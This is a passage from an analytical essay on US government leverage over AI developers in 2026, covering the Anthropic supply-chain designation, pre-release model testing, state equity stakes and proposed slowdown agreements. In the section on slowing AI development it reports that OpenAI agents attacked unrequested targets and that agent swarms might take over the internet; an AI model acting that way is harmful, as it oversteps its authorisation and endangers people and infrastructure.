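The majority agreed that it mattered little whether Anthropic had a remote off-switch, because the company trains its own limits into each new version of Claude and the department would eventually need new versions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges also noted times when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention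 was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. The episode supports the claim that a supplier's restrictions can interfere with public work, but not the claim that Anthropic would sabotage it.

The majority did not require the department to try milder measures, such as checking each contractor's use of Claude, because the secretary could reasonably prefer "a clean break". The lack of advance notice did not change the result either, because the judges thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to change its mind.

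Katsas disagreed most directly with Lin over retaliation. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that the department had signed a large contract with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. He argued that the department acted only when Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, and he read Hegseth's angry post as mostly a complaint about that refusal.

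Both courts relied on timing, but Katsas pointed to the department's long tolerance of Anthropic's advocacy, while Lin pointed to its long tolerance of Anthropic's restrictions. The change came in February, when Anthropic refused the new clause and criticised it in public. Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement, so the dates cannot separate the refusal from the criticism as a cause.

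The breadth of the February measures is better evidence of an intent to punish Anthropic. The department may have removed Claude from its own systems to keep a supplier's restrictions out of military operations, and any president might have done the same. But that reason cannot explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. Lin was judging all these measures together, while the D.C. Circuit was deciding whether the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The department may therefore have had a legitimate reason to drop Anthropic, and the president and Hegseth may also have used the occasion to punish it.

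Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling. Because the Act uses "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive conduct. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI had announced a deal to supply the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The threat of the label could weaken any limits that OpenAI or another supplier later wanted to keep.

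Objections to the designation came from across the political spectrum. The Cato Institute joined civil liberties groups in a brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean Ball signed another with the Foundation for American Innovation, several months before he went to work for OpenAI. The American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had taken Anthropic's side in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The association's members sell to the government, so they have a direct interest in a narrow definition.

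On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's record described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

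Lin's judgment remained in effect after the Washington ruling, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth nonetheless announced that the D.C. Circuit had "confirmed" Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court had upheld the designation under one statute, but the judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under a second, narrower statute.

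### Executive Order 14409

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was working out how to examine new models before their release. In May it dropped a draft order with a 90-day period for review. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which shortened the period to 30 days. The scheme has several steps:

1. Officials compare a model with a classified benchmark.
2. The government can designate a model on the basis of the result.
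3. The developer of a designated model gives the government access to it during a 30-day window.
4. The scheme also provides for access by "trusted partners".

The order includes a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

The difference between 30 and 90 days matters a lot because AI developers replace their models so quickly. If a developer released a new model every four months and could not sell it during the review, a 30-day review would take up a quarter of the time before the next release, and a 90-day review three quarters. The developer could lose less selling time by submitting the model while still finishing other work on it, but would then have to ensure that later changes did not make the government's results out of date.

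Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to close its Fable and Mythos models to everyone. Export restrictions, unlike the tests, are compulsory. To bar only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. The restriction later ended, but other developers had seen how quickly the government could take a new model off the market.

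The evidence of political motive is weaker here than in the contract dispute, because the Commerce Department had a specific concern about one model's safeguards and parts of the government were by then working closely with Anthropic. Lin's order records that Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House in April, and cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. But Frazier's complaint about unequal treatment is still serious.

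OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.6 model a limited release. This is harder to interpret, because a developer may have its own reasons to release a model gradually. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April to let its partners fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. A limited release is evidence of government control only if the developer would otherwise have released the model more widely.

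The administration completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on known questions without making them safer. But these reasons do not explain why the public could not know what kinds of risk count, how long a decision may take, or how a developer can challenge one.

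### Whether the scheme is a licence in practice

Like Londoño, Ball and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, call the arrangement de facto licensing. Ball and the Center disagree about much else in politics, so the description is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint, although Ball's current employer is subject to the arrangement.

The scheme can be called a licence if developers expect to be penalised for releasing a model without the government's agreement and cannot easily avoid the penalty. The June letter supports both conditions, but it did not punish Anthropic for refusing a test, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a company that did refuse. The case for calling the scheme a licence would be much weaker if a developer declined the tests, released a powerful model and faced no consequences.

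Officials can reasonably answer that a model able to find and exploit software flaws may put hospitals, banks and power companies at risk within days of its release, and that the government knows things about foreign hackers that no developer does. Anthropic's caution with Mythos suggests that this danger is real. If it is, some examination before release is sensible even on the narrow view of regulation that many classical liberals accept. Their objection is then mainly to the government's use of secret criteria and of penalties borrowed from laws written for other purposes.

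Just Security describes the result as rule by control of access. The government controls chokepoints that a developer has to pass through to reach its customers, instead of passing a general law about AI models. In 2026 these chokepoints included federal contracts, access to foreign users and the classified tests. This method is quick because it needs no new statute, and it lets officials deal with a single company or even a single model. It also makes unequal treatment easier, because there may be no general rule to compare a decision against.

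Just Security also argues that this way of governing can suit large firms, which can afford staff who have security clearances and staff who know the officials concerned. Being one of the "trusted partners" may also be commercially valuable, since they can learn what a new model does before their competitors do. Large firms may therefore gain, without asking for it, some of the protection from newcomers that Stigler described. However, the largest developers have also been the main targets, and Anthropic did not benefit from the events of February.

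### What a licensing law would have changed

The government did all of this without a licensing statute. Libertarians argue that if officials could do this under laws about sabotage and exports, they would do worse with a law that required their approval for every model. Defenders of oversight reply that officials improvised because Congress had given them no proper procedure, and that a statute with public criteria and a right of appeal would have limited them.

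The two Anthropic rulings allow a partial test of these claims, because the same department used two statutes against the same company over the same dispute. The government lost under Section 3252, which defines risk narrowly, and won under the 2018 Act, which defines it more broadly. Different judges heard the two cases, and they disagreed on free speech. But the D.C. Circuit accepted Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, which suggests that the wording accounts for part of the difference. Congress can apparently restrain officials by defining their powers tightly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a careful licensing law. But Congress meant the 2018 Act to protect government supply chains, and its wording was loose enough for officials to apply it to an American company that had openly refused a contract term.

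Legal procedures did not prevent the abuse that Lin found. Section 3252 already required a reasoned finding and an explanation to Congress, and Hegseth did not properly provide either. The requirements did give Anthropic specific violations to challenge in court. It won a temporary order 27 days after the ban and a final judgment six months after the ban, while its sales were growing fast. A start-up that depended on one government contract might not have survived the first month. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the designation unprecedented, so such a firm would also have had no earlier victory to reassure its investors.

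The testing scheme gives a company much less to challenge in court, because the government may not issue a formal refusal or publish a standard to compare it with. A statute could set out the standard publicly and require written decisions. Companies now take a risk if they ignore the government's wishes, but a statute could also make refusals legally binding, so that ignoring one would break the law.

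## Government shareholdings in AI companies

A government can also gain power over an AI company by owning shares in it, whether or not the shares carry votes. In 2025 the Trump administration began taking stakes in American firms, and in 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each suggested that the government take stakes in AI developers. By early December 2026 no frontier developer had announced a deal to hand over shares, and Congress had not passed a law requiring one. But the government already owned nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and libertarians feared that it would take stakes in AI developers too.

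### The Intel deal and the federal portfolio

Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake costing $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits.

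The government received no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government did not intend to meddle in the business, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). But earlier that month Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't will take a 9.9% ownership stake in Intel*, so he could put pressure on the company even without a government stake.

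*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) put the value of the Intel shares at $42 billion by July 2026, nearly five times what they cost. But one profitable investment is weak evidence about the policy. During the financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold.

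Three Cato Institute analysts have tracked the portfolio's growth. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, counted 12 firms in February. Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, counted 34 by 2 October, and DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, counted 40 three weeks later. The companies make chips, mine critical minerals, build quantum computers or work in nuclear energy. Some supply AI developers, but none is a frontier developer.

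The government does not publish a full list of these holdings. Roytburg found that at least four agencies hold them, and that only one of the four, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own shares, under a 2018 law meant for projects abroad. The holdings have no special inspector general or oversight panel like those Congress created in 2008 to watch its $700 billion rescue fund.

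In the Lawfare article *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) contrasts the new stakes with past bailouts, calling the stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". She is right about the lack of an exit strategy, since Intel's announcement gave no date for selling the shares. "Control" fits Intel less well, because the government promised to give up most of its votes there.

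### What Trump, OpenAI and Sanders proposed

On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three days later, Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, cited news reports that officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or splitting profits. In July, however, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that no such discussion had taken place with Anthropic. Trump had still not committed himself by October, and *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quoted him as telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

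OpenAI has reportedly offered to donate 1% to 5% of its equity to a Public Wealth Fund, which would pass the returns on to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had discussed the plan with the White House for more than a year. According to Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Altman also wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% each.

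Altman says the offer would let Americans share in AI's gains. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, suggests that he might also want government contracts, or a friendlier president before OpenAI sells shares to the public. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the gift would cost its owners $50 billion, which is a lot to pay for goodwill. But if its competitors all had to give the same proportion, OpenAI would not be at a disadvantage.

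Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that goes much further. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take half the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. According to his summary, it covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Reason (2026) noted that a threshold based on sales would include AI companies that do not yet make a profit.

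The companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The tax would also apply to any shares issued later, so the government's half would not shrink. A seven-member commission would hold the government's shares, cast the votes and choose directors for each company's board.

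| | Intel deal (2025) | OpenAI's offer (2026) | Sanders's bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9.9% | 1–5%, and 5% from other leading developers | 50% |
| Votes | With Intel's board on most matters | Not announced | Full voting rights |
| Board seats | None | Not announced | Yes |
| Payment | $8.9 billion in existing awards | None, a donation | None, a tax paid in shares |
| Stated purpose | Secure chipmaking and a return for taxpayers | Share AI's gains with citizens | Share the gains and control the companies |
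| Status | In force | No agreement announced | Not enacted |

Roll Call (2026) thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Even once Democrats control both chambers, Trump could veto it.

Full nationalisation has had fewer advocates. Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, argued for it in Politico in 2023, comparing AI to atomic energy. Sanders's bill would leave private investors with half of each company but give the government nearly as much control as nationalisation would.

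### The referee with a share in the team

Libertarians object to government shareholdings in AI companies partly because the government already regulates these companies, buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, compares a government that also owns shares to a referee who has a financial stake in one of the teams in a basketball final. Even if the referee makes every call honestly, the losing side has good reason to doubt it.

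When the government owns shares in a company, that company's competitors may suffer before the regulator does anything. Lenders may offer the government-backed company cheaper loans because they expect the government to rescue it. Federal departments may prefer its products, and so may private firms that want to please the White House. The Washington Examiner's *The dangers of Trump's venture socialism* quotes DeHaven's warning that government equity puts other firms, including smaller ones, at a disadvantage.

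Thierer adds a version of Hayek's argument about knowledge. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and expects officials who co-own AI systems to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue. His argument is a serious problem for Sanders's bill, which would put public directors on every major developer's board. But a fund that held 5% of each company and never voted would not have to choose between technical approaches.

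### What a safety rule would cost the state

Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, or $100 billion. A state with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion if it adopted the rule, and a state with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. A government that weighed everyone's losses would compare the full $100 billion with the harm prevented, whatever its stake, because the loss to private investors matters too. But officials have to balance this year's budget, while the disaster the rule is meant to prevent might never happen, or might happen after they leave office. A larger stake therefore gives them more reason to reject a rule that the public needs.

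The state's interest also depends on whether it owns shares in one company or all of them. The table shows the state's gain or loss from three decisions, assuming A and B are the only companies in the market.

| Regulator's decision | State owns 5% of A only | State owns 5% of A and B | State owns 50% of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a safety rule that costs A $100 billion | −$5 billion | −$5 billion | −$50 billion |
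| Adopt a rule that moves $100 billion in value from B to A | +$5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Keep out newcomers, adding $50 billion each to A and B | +$2.5 billion | +$5 billion | +$50 billion |

If every leading AI company gave the state the same share, as Altman suggests, the state would have no financial reason to favour one over another. It would still have a financial reason to resist safety rules, and a stronger one to protect all the existing companies from newcomers. Stigler expected companies to seek such protection from their regulator, and if the state owned half the industry, the Treasury would have much the same interest in granting it.

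Voters could acquire the same interest. Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. Each American would receive a little over $1,000. If new safety rules reduced the fund's value by 10%, everyone would receive about $100 less. People might accept this for the sake of safety, but a politician who opposed the rules could easily campaign on the smaller payments.

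There is some evidence that governments are lenient towards what they own. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public facilities in the United States broke federal clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised. The public facilities were mostly local utilities and hospitals wholly owned by government, whose fines would have fallen on taxpayers or patients, so a minority stake in a technology company could have a much smaller effect.

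The General Motors case is less clear. In 2010, when the Treasury was the company's largest shareholder, the federal car-safety agency declined to open an investigation into its faulty ignition switches, which contributed to more than a hundred deaths. But the agency had also declined in 2007, before the government owned any shares, which suggests it could miss the problem without a conflict of interest.

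Taxes on profits already give the state a weaker version of this interest. If the safety rule cut the company's taxable profits by $10 billion a year, the federal government would lose $2.1 billion a year at the current 21% corporate rate. Within three years, this would exceed the $5 billion loss on a 5% stake. The tax interest still influences officials less, because the Treasury taxes every profitable company. If customers move from one developer to another, it recovers much of the money, so it has little reason to favour either. Officials also have no share price to watch or shareholding to defend. A stake would add an interest that is more visible and tied to particular companies.

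### Power inside the boardroom

Ownership can also let officials influence a company without using a regulator. The clearest American example is the government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain company decisions. Trump obtained the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy U.S. Steel. *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025), written by a law professor for Dorf on Law, argues that the national security objections to the sale were a pretext, and that both Biden and Trump were courting steelworkers, a small but politically important group.

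In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to the Wall Street Journal, Lutnick told the company that Trump would invoke the golden share to veto the plan, and the company reversed its decision. The workers probably welcomed this, and one purpose of the share was to protect plants. But the government did not have to hold a hearing, publish reasons or show that the plan broke a law.

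A similar share in an AI developer could cover much more sensitive decisions, such as whether to release a model or what it may say about politics. When the Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, it had to rely on procurement statutes, and Anthropic could argue in court that officials had misused them. With a golden share that covered government contracts, the president might have overruled the company privately. Anthropic could still have claimed in court that he had violated the Constitution, but it would have lost many of its arguments about the limits Congress had set.

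Golden shares remain rare. The investment bank Jefferies describes most federal stakes as minority holdings that leave management alone, with U.S. Steel as the exception. Smitson thinks a newer Pentagon stake in a tungsten business looks like another golden share. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even small stakes give the government considerable leverage, letting it act like an activist investor who pushes a company to change its plans.

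Sanders's bill is designed to give the public directors power. They would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt the company's owners. Shareholders could not sue them, or private directors who voted with them, for doing so. These goals conflict so often that a director could justify almost any decision by citing one of them. This makes the directors' mandate as vague as the standard the FCC applies to broadcasters.

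The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also warns that Sanders's bill could weaken competition between AI companies. American antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competing firms, because the firms could coordinate through that person. Under the bill, directors who answered to a single commission would sit on the boards of all the major AI companies. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but its directors would pursue the same goals with knowledge of every company's plans.

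### What one party leaves to the other

DeHaven's main political argument is that Republicans cannot object to Sanders's plan on principle after accepting Trump's stakes. Democrats could cite Intel and U.S. Steel to justify government stakes in AI, housing or health care. *Trump's Corporate Stakes Are a Gift to the Next Democratic President* (DeHaven, 2026) urges Republicans to end the experiment with corporate stakes while they still can.

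Some Democrats want to keep this policy. DeHaven quotes Daleep Singh, a former economic adviser to President Biden, who said in January 2026 that "we have to institutionalize industrial policy". Sanders supported the Intel stake soon after Trump announced it, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

The idea predates Trump's stakes. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren tried and failed to amend the CHIPS Act so that companies would have to offer the government shares or similar rights in return for subsidies. In late 2024 Biden's aides were also working on a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Trump's stakes have made a later Democratic programme easier to defend, but Democrats might well have proposed one anyway.

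A change of government could also harm the companies that accepted government stakes. Political Wire's *Democrats Eye Trump's Stakes in Companies* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Democrats, having won both chambers, plan to scrutinise companies that sought the president's favour. There are good grounds for an investigation. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, though nobody has alleged insider trading and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. But an AI developer weighing a government stake would have to consider that the next president might treat it as an ally of the last one.

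### The case for public ownership

Sanders considers AI a public resource whose profits the public should share, because developers train AI models on books, songs, photographs and conversations that millions of people produced. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, he also argues that a few billionaires should not decide the future of the technology, and that the public must be able to slow it down.

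The argument about training data supports some form of payment better than half-ownership. The people who wrote the books have a more direct claim than the Treasury. The bill would also take a half share in companies that build robots or data centres, some of which may have used little of the public's writing. The argument about power does not have this weakness, because it applies to any company whose decisions affect millions of people who have no say in them.

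Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, develop the democratic argument in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They ask whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They do not defend the way Trump acquired the government's stakes, and complain that it involved little or no public debate. But they note that governments across Europe and Asia own shares in important companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and credit this ownership with limiting the movement of jobs abroad.

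Libertarians who want to leave AI companies in private hands have to answer this argument, because if the state doesn't control a powerful company, its executives do. An elected government at least has to face voters, whereas competition is a poor limit on executives if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models.

Volkswagen is an awkward example for Wilkins and Tucker, though. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes and has seats on the supervisory board, and it has helped to protect jobs there. Yet for years the company fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and American regulators, who had no stake in Volkswagen, exposed the fraud in 2015. Lower Saxony's premier later admitted that his office had shown Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the scandal before he gave it. Public ownership gave local workers some influence over the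 company but did little to protect people from the exhaust fumes.

There is also a security case for government stakes. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that they can deter foreign takeovers and steady the finances of companies that produce semiconductors or rare earths, though it admits the danger of political interference. Singh, quoted in Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool*, thinks equity makes most sense for projects that need a lot of money, take ten years or more to pay off and carry risks that private investors avoid. A rare-earth mine fits this description much better than OpenAI, which loses money but which private investors have been eager to fund.

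### Norway and Alaska

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as places where ordinary people already benefit from public wealth. Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. DeHaven replies that both funds grew out of oil and minerals that the government owned or controlled, and that neither began by taking half of private companies or appointing political directors to their boards.

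He is right about Alaska, which saves part of the royalties from oil on state land. Norway's history is more mixed. Much of its oil money comes from a 78% tax on private oil companies' profits, so it did take a very large share of a private industry's gains, but it took cash and left the companies' shares with their owners.

The way Norway invests the money is a bigger problem for Sanders's comparison. Its main fund buys shares only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. It owns small parts of thousands of businesses that Norwegian officials mostly don't regulate. They include Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians already have a public stake in American AI. Sanders's fund would hold half of each company in one domestic industry, and the government that owned the fund would also regulate that industry.

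Equinor, the oil company that is 67% state-owned, is a better Norwegian comparison for his plan. One ministry manages the state's shares, and a separate safety authority inspects oil platforms. Equinor's continued success counts against the claim that state ownership must ruin a business. However, Norway built these institutions over decades, and its politicians have seldom used them to punish companies for their opinions.

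For decades Alaska used a formula to set its popular annual dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's highest court upheld his power to do so. Alaskan politicians have argued about the amount almost every year since. An American AI dividend, funded by a much more volatile industry, would probably cause similar arguments in Congress.

The dividend would also make it harder for Sanders to keep control of the companies. His fund would have to pay out 5% of its value each year, but many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so it would have to sell shares to raise the rest. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. The commission could keep the shares by making the companies pay larger dividends, but that would leave them less money for research, safety work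 or new computing equipment.

He adds in his summary that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but the fund and its annual payments would shrink, and people who had come to rely on the payments would regard that as a loss.

### Non-voting shares, independent funds and plain taxes

Non-voting shares would prevent officials from openly running a company, and the Intel deal comes close to this arrangement. Such shares would not satisfy people who want public control. The LPE Project, a left-leaning legal forum, complains that taxpayers in the Intel deal "inherit risk without control". They would not fully satisfy libertarians either, because the state would lose the same $5 billion from the safety rule whether or not its 5% stake carried votes.

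A government can also use a contract to influence a company without any votes. The Intel agreement lets the government buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip factories. Intel's board is free to sell the factories, but at the July 2026 share price of about $97, the government's right to buy those shares would then be worth roughly $17 billion, mostly at the expense of other shareholders.

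An independent fund could limit the president's influence over the shares. To this end, Sanders's bill would have Congress draw up a list of candidates and allow no more than four of the seven commissioners to come from one party. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, though, a president could probably dismiss any commissioners who voted the shares in a way he disliked. He would need the Senate to confirm their replacements, but the threat of dismissal might influence the remaining commissioners.

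A more promising American model is the Thrift Savings Plan, which invests federal employees' retirement money in funds that follow broad market indexes. The law forbids government officials to vote the shares. An AI dividend fund like this could buy small stakes in companies across the whole economy and pay citizens from the returns. The public would get less of the gain if AI companies grew much faster than other companies, but officials would have little power over any one developer and little reason to protect it.

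Thierer's alternative to government shareholdings is a broad tax. Congress would set the rate in public and apply it to every company, and the state would own no shares that a president could use to influence companies. Norway has shown that a heavy tax on profits can pay for a very large public fund. The main weakness of a profits tax is that an AI company may become very valuable years before it reports a profit, whereas a government stake would gain value as the company did. Congress could partly deal with this by taxing investors' gains when they sell their shares.

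A tax would share the money without giving officials board seats, which would address much of the libertarian objection. It would not meet Sanders's demand for democratic control, because a government that only collects taxes cannot tell a developer to slow down.

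## Agreements to slow AI development, and who would enforce them

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to, but none wanted to do it alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

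Sam Altman said after the same incident, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI researchers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition went further, and one of them compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

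### Why companies race when they would rather not

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because each company still does better by breaking the promise. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking developers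 to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out.

An enforcer could change the companies' choice by fining any company that raced. In this example, any fine above 1 makes slowing the better option whatever the other company does. But if the enforcer caught only one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed 10. This is why Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same access as an employee. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

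Companies might also keep an agreement without an enforcer if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each of two companies slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in each later round, so cheating brings no net gain on average if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Frontier developers release models often enough to have many chances to retaliate. But they would need to see what their competitors were doing, and the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter a company that could get so far ahead that nobody ever caught up. Amodei's worry about AI that builds its own successors is partly that it could give one company such a lead.

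If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow AI development, all ten would keep it only about 35% of the time. Real agreements would be harder to keep than this hypothetical one. An American enforcer could not fine a Chinese developer that refused to slow down. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

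The payoffs are also guesses. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely might give each company 3.5 when both race, because useful products would arrive sooner. Then both companies would be better off racing, and an agreement to slow down would only do harm.

### The cartel objection

The table includes only the two companies. Two oil producers deciding whether to cut output to raise prices could face the same numbers, and their customers would benefit if distrust kept them from agreeing. Libertarians therefore object that an agreement among leading AI companies to limit what they produce is a cartel, whatever its purpose. Such an agreement might still be worth having if it prevented more harm to the public than the delay caused, but the companies are poor judges of whether it would.

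Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to fail because members cheat secretly and the others struggle to detect it. Embedded evaluators would help AI companies detect such cheating. Evaluators who were better at verifying a safety agreement would therefore also be better able to hold a cartel together.

Some libertarians oppose antitrust law altogether because they think companies should be free to make any contract that does not involve force or fraud. They have little reason to object to an antitrust exemption that only lets companies discuss slowing AI development. They object when the state punishes companies that leave the agreement or never joined it. The enforcer would have to decide which models count as frontier models, how fast is too fast, and whether a newcomer must wait, so it would effectively decide who may compete.

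Congress tried something similar in 1933, when it suspended antitrust law for industries that adopted "codes of fair competition" with the president's approval. Trade associations wrote many of the codes. In 1934 New Jersey, which had a matching state law, jailed a tailor named Jacob Maged for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code required 40. The Supreme Court struck down the federal scheme in 1935. The scheme was meant to end the Depression, and the officials who ran it were probably as sincere as most people who now worry about AI.

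Politicians can also threaten to take an exemption away. Professional baseball has been exempt from antitrust law since a 1922 Supreme Court ruling. In 2021 the league moved its All-Star Game out of Atlanta in protest at Georgia's new voting law, and Ted Cruz and other Republican senators introduced a bill to end the exemption. The bill failed, and only Congress or the Court could remove baseball's protection. An AI company whose waiver depended on an official would be much easier to threaten. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials can end such an agreement at any time, and a company they excluded from it would lose its legal protection while its competitors kept theirs.

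Amodei has an answer to the charge that he wants to keep out competitors. In a post archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". The leaders would lose part of their advantage, which a normal cartel would never accept. But a challenger that caught up would then face the same limit, so it would find it hard to overtake the leader. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company may be sincere and still be a bad choice to set the pace, which is the problem in the story of bootleggers and Baptists.

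### What antitrust law allows

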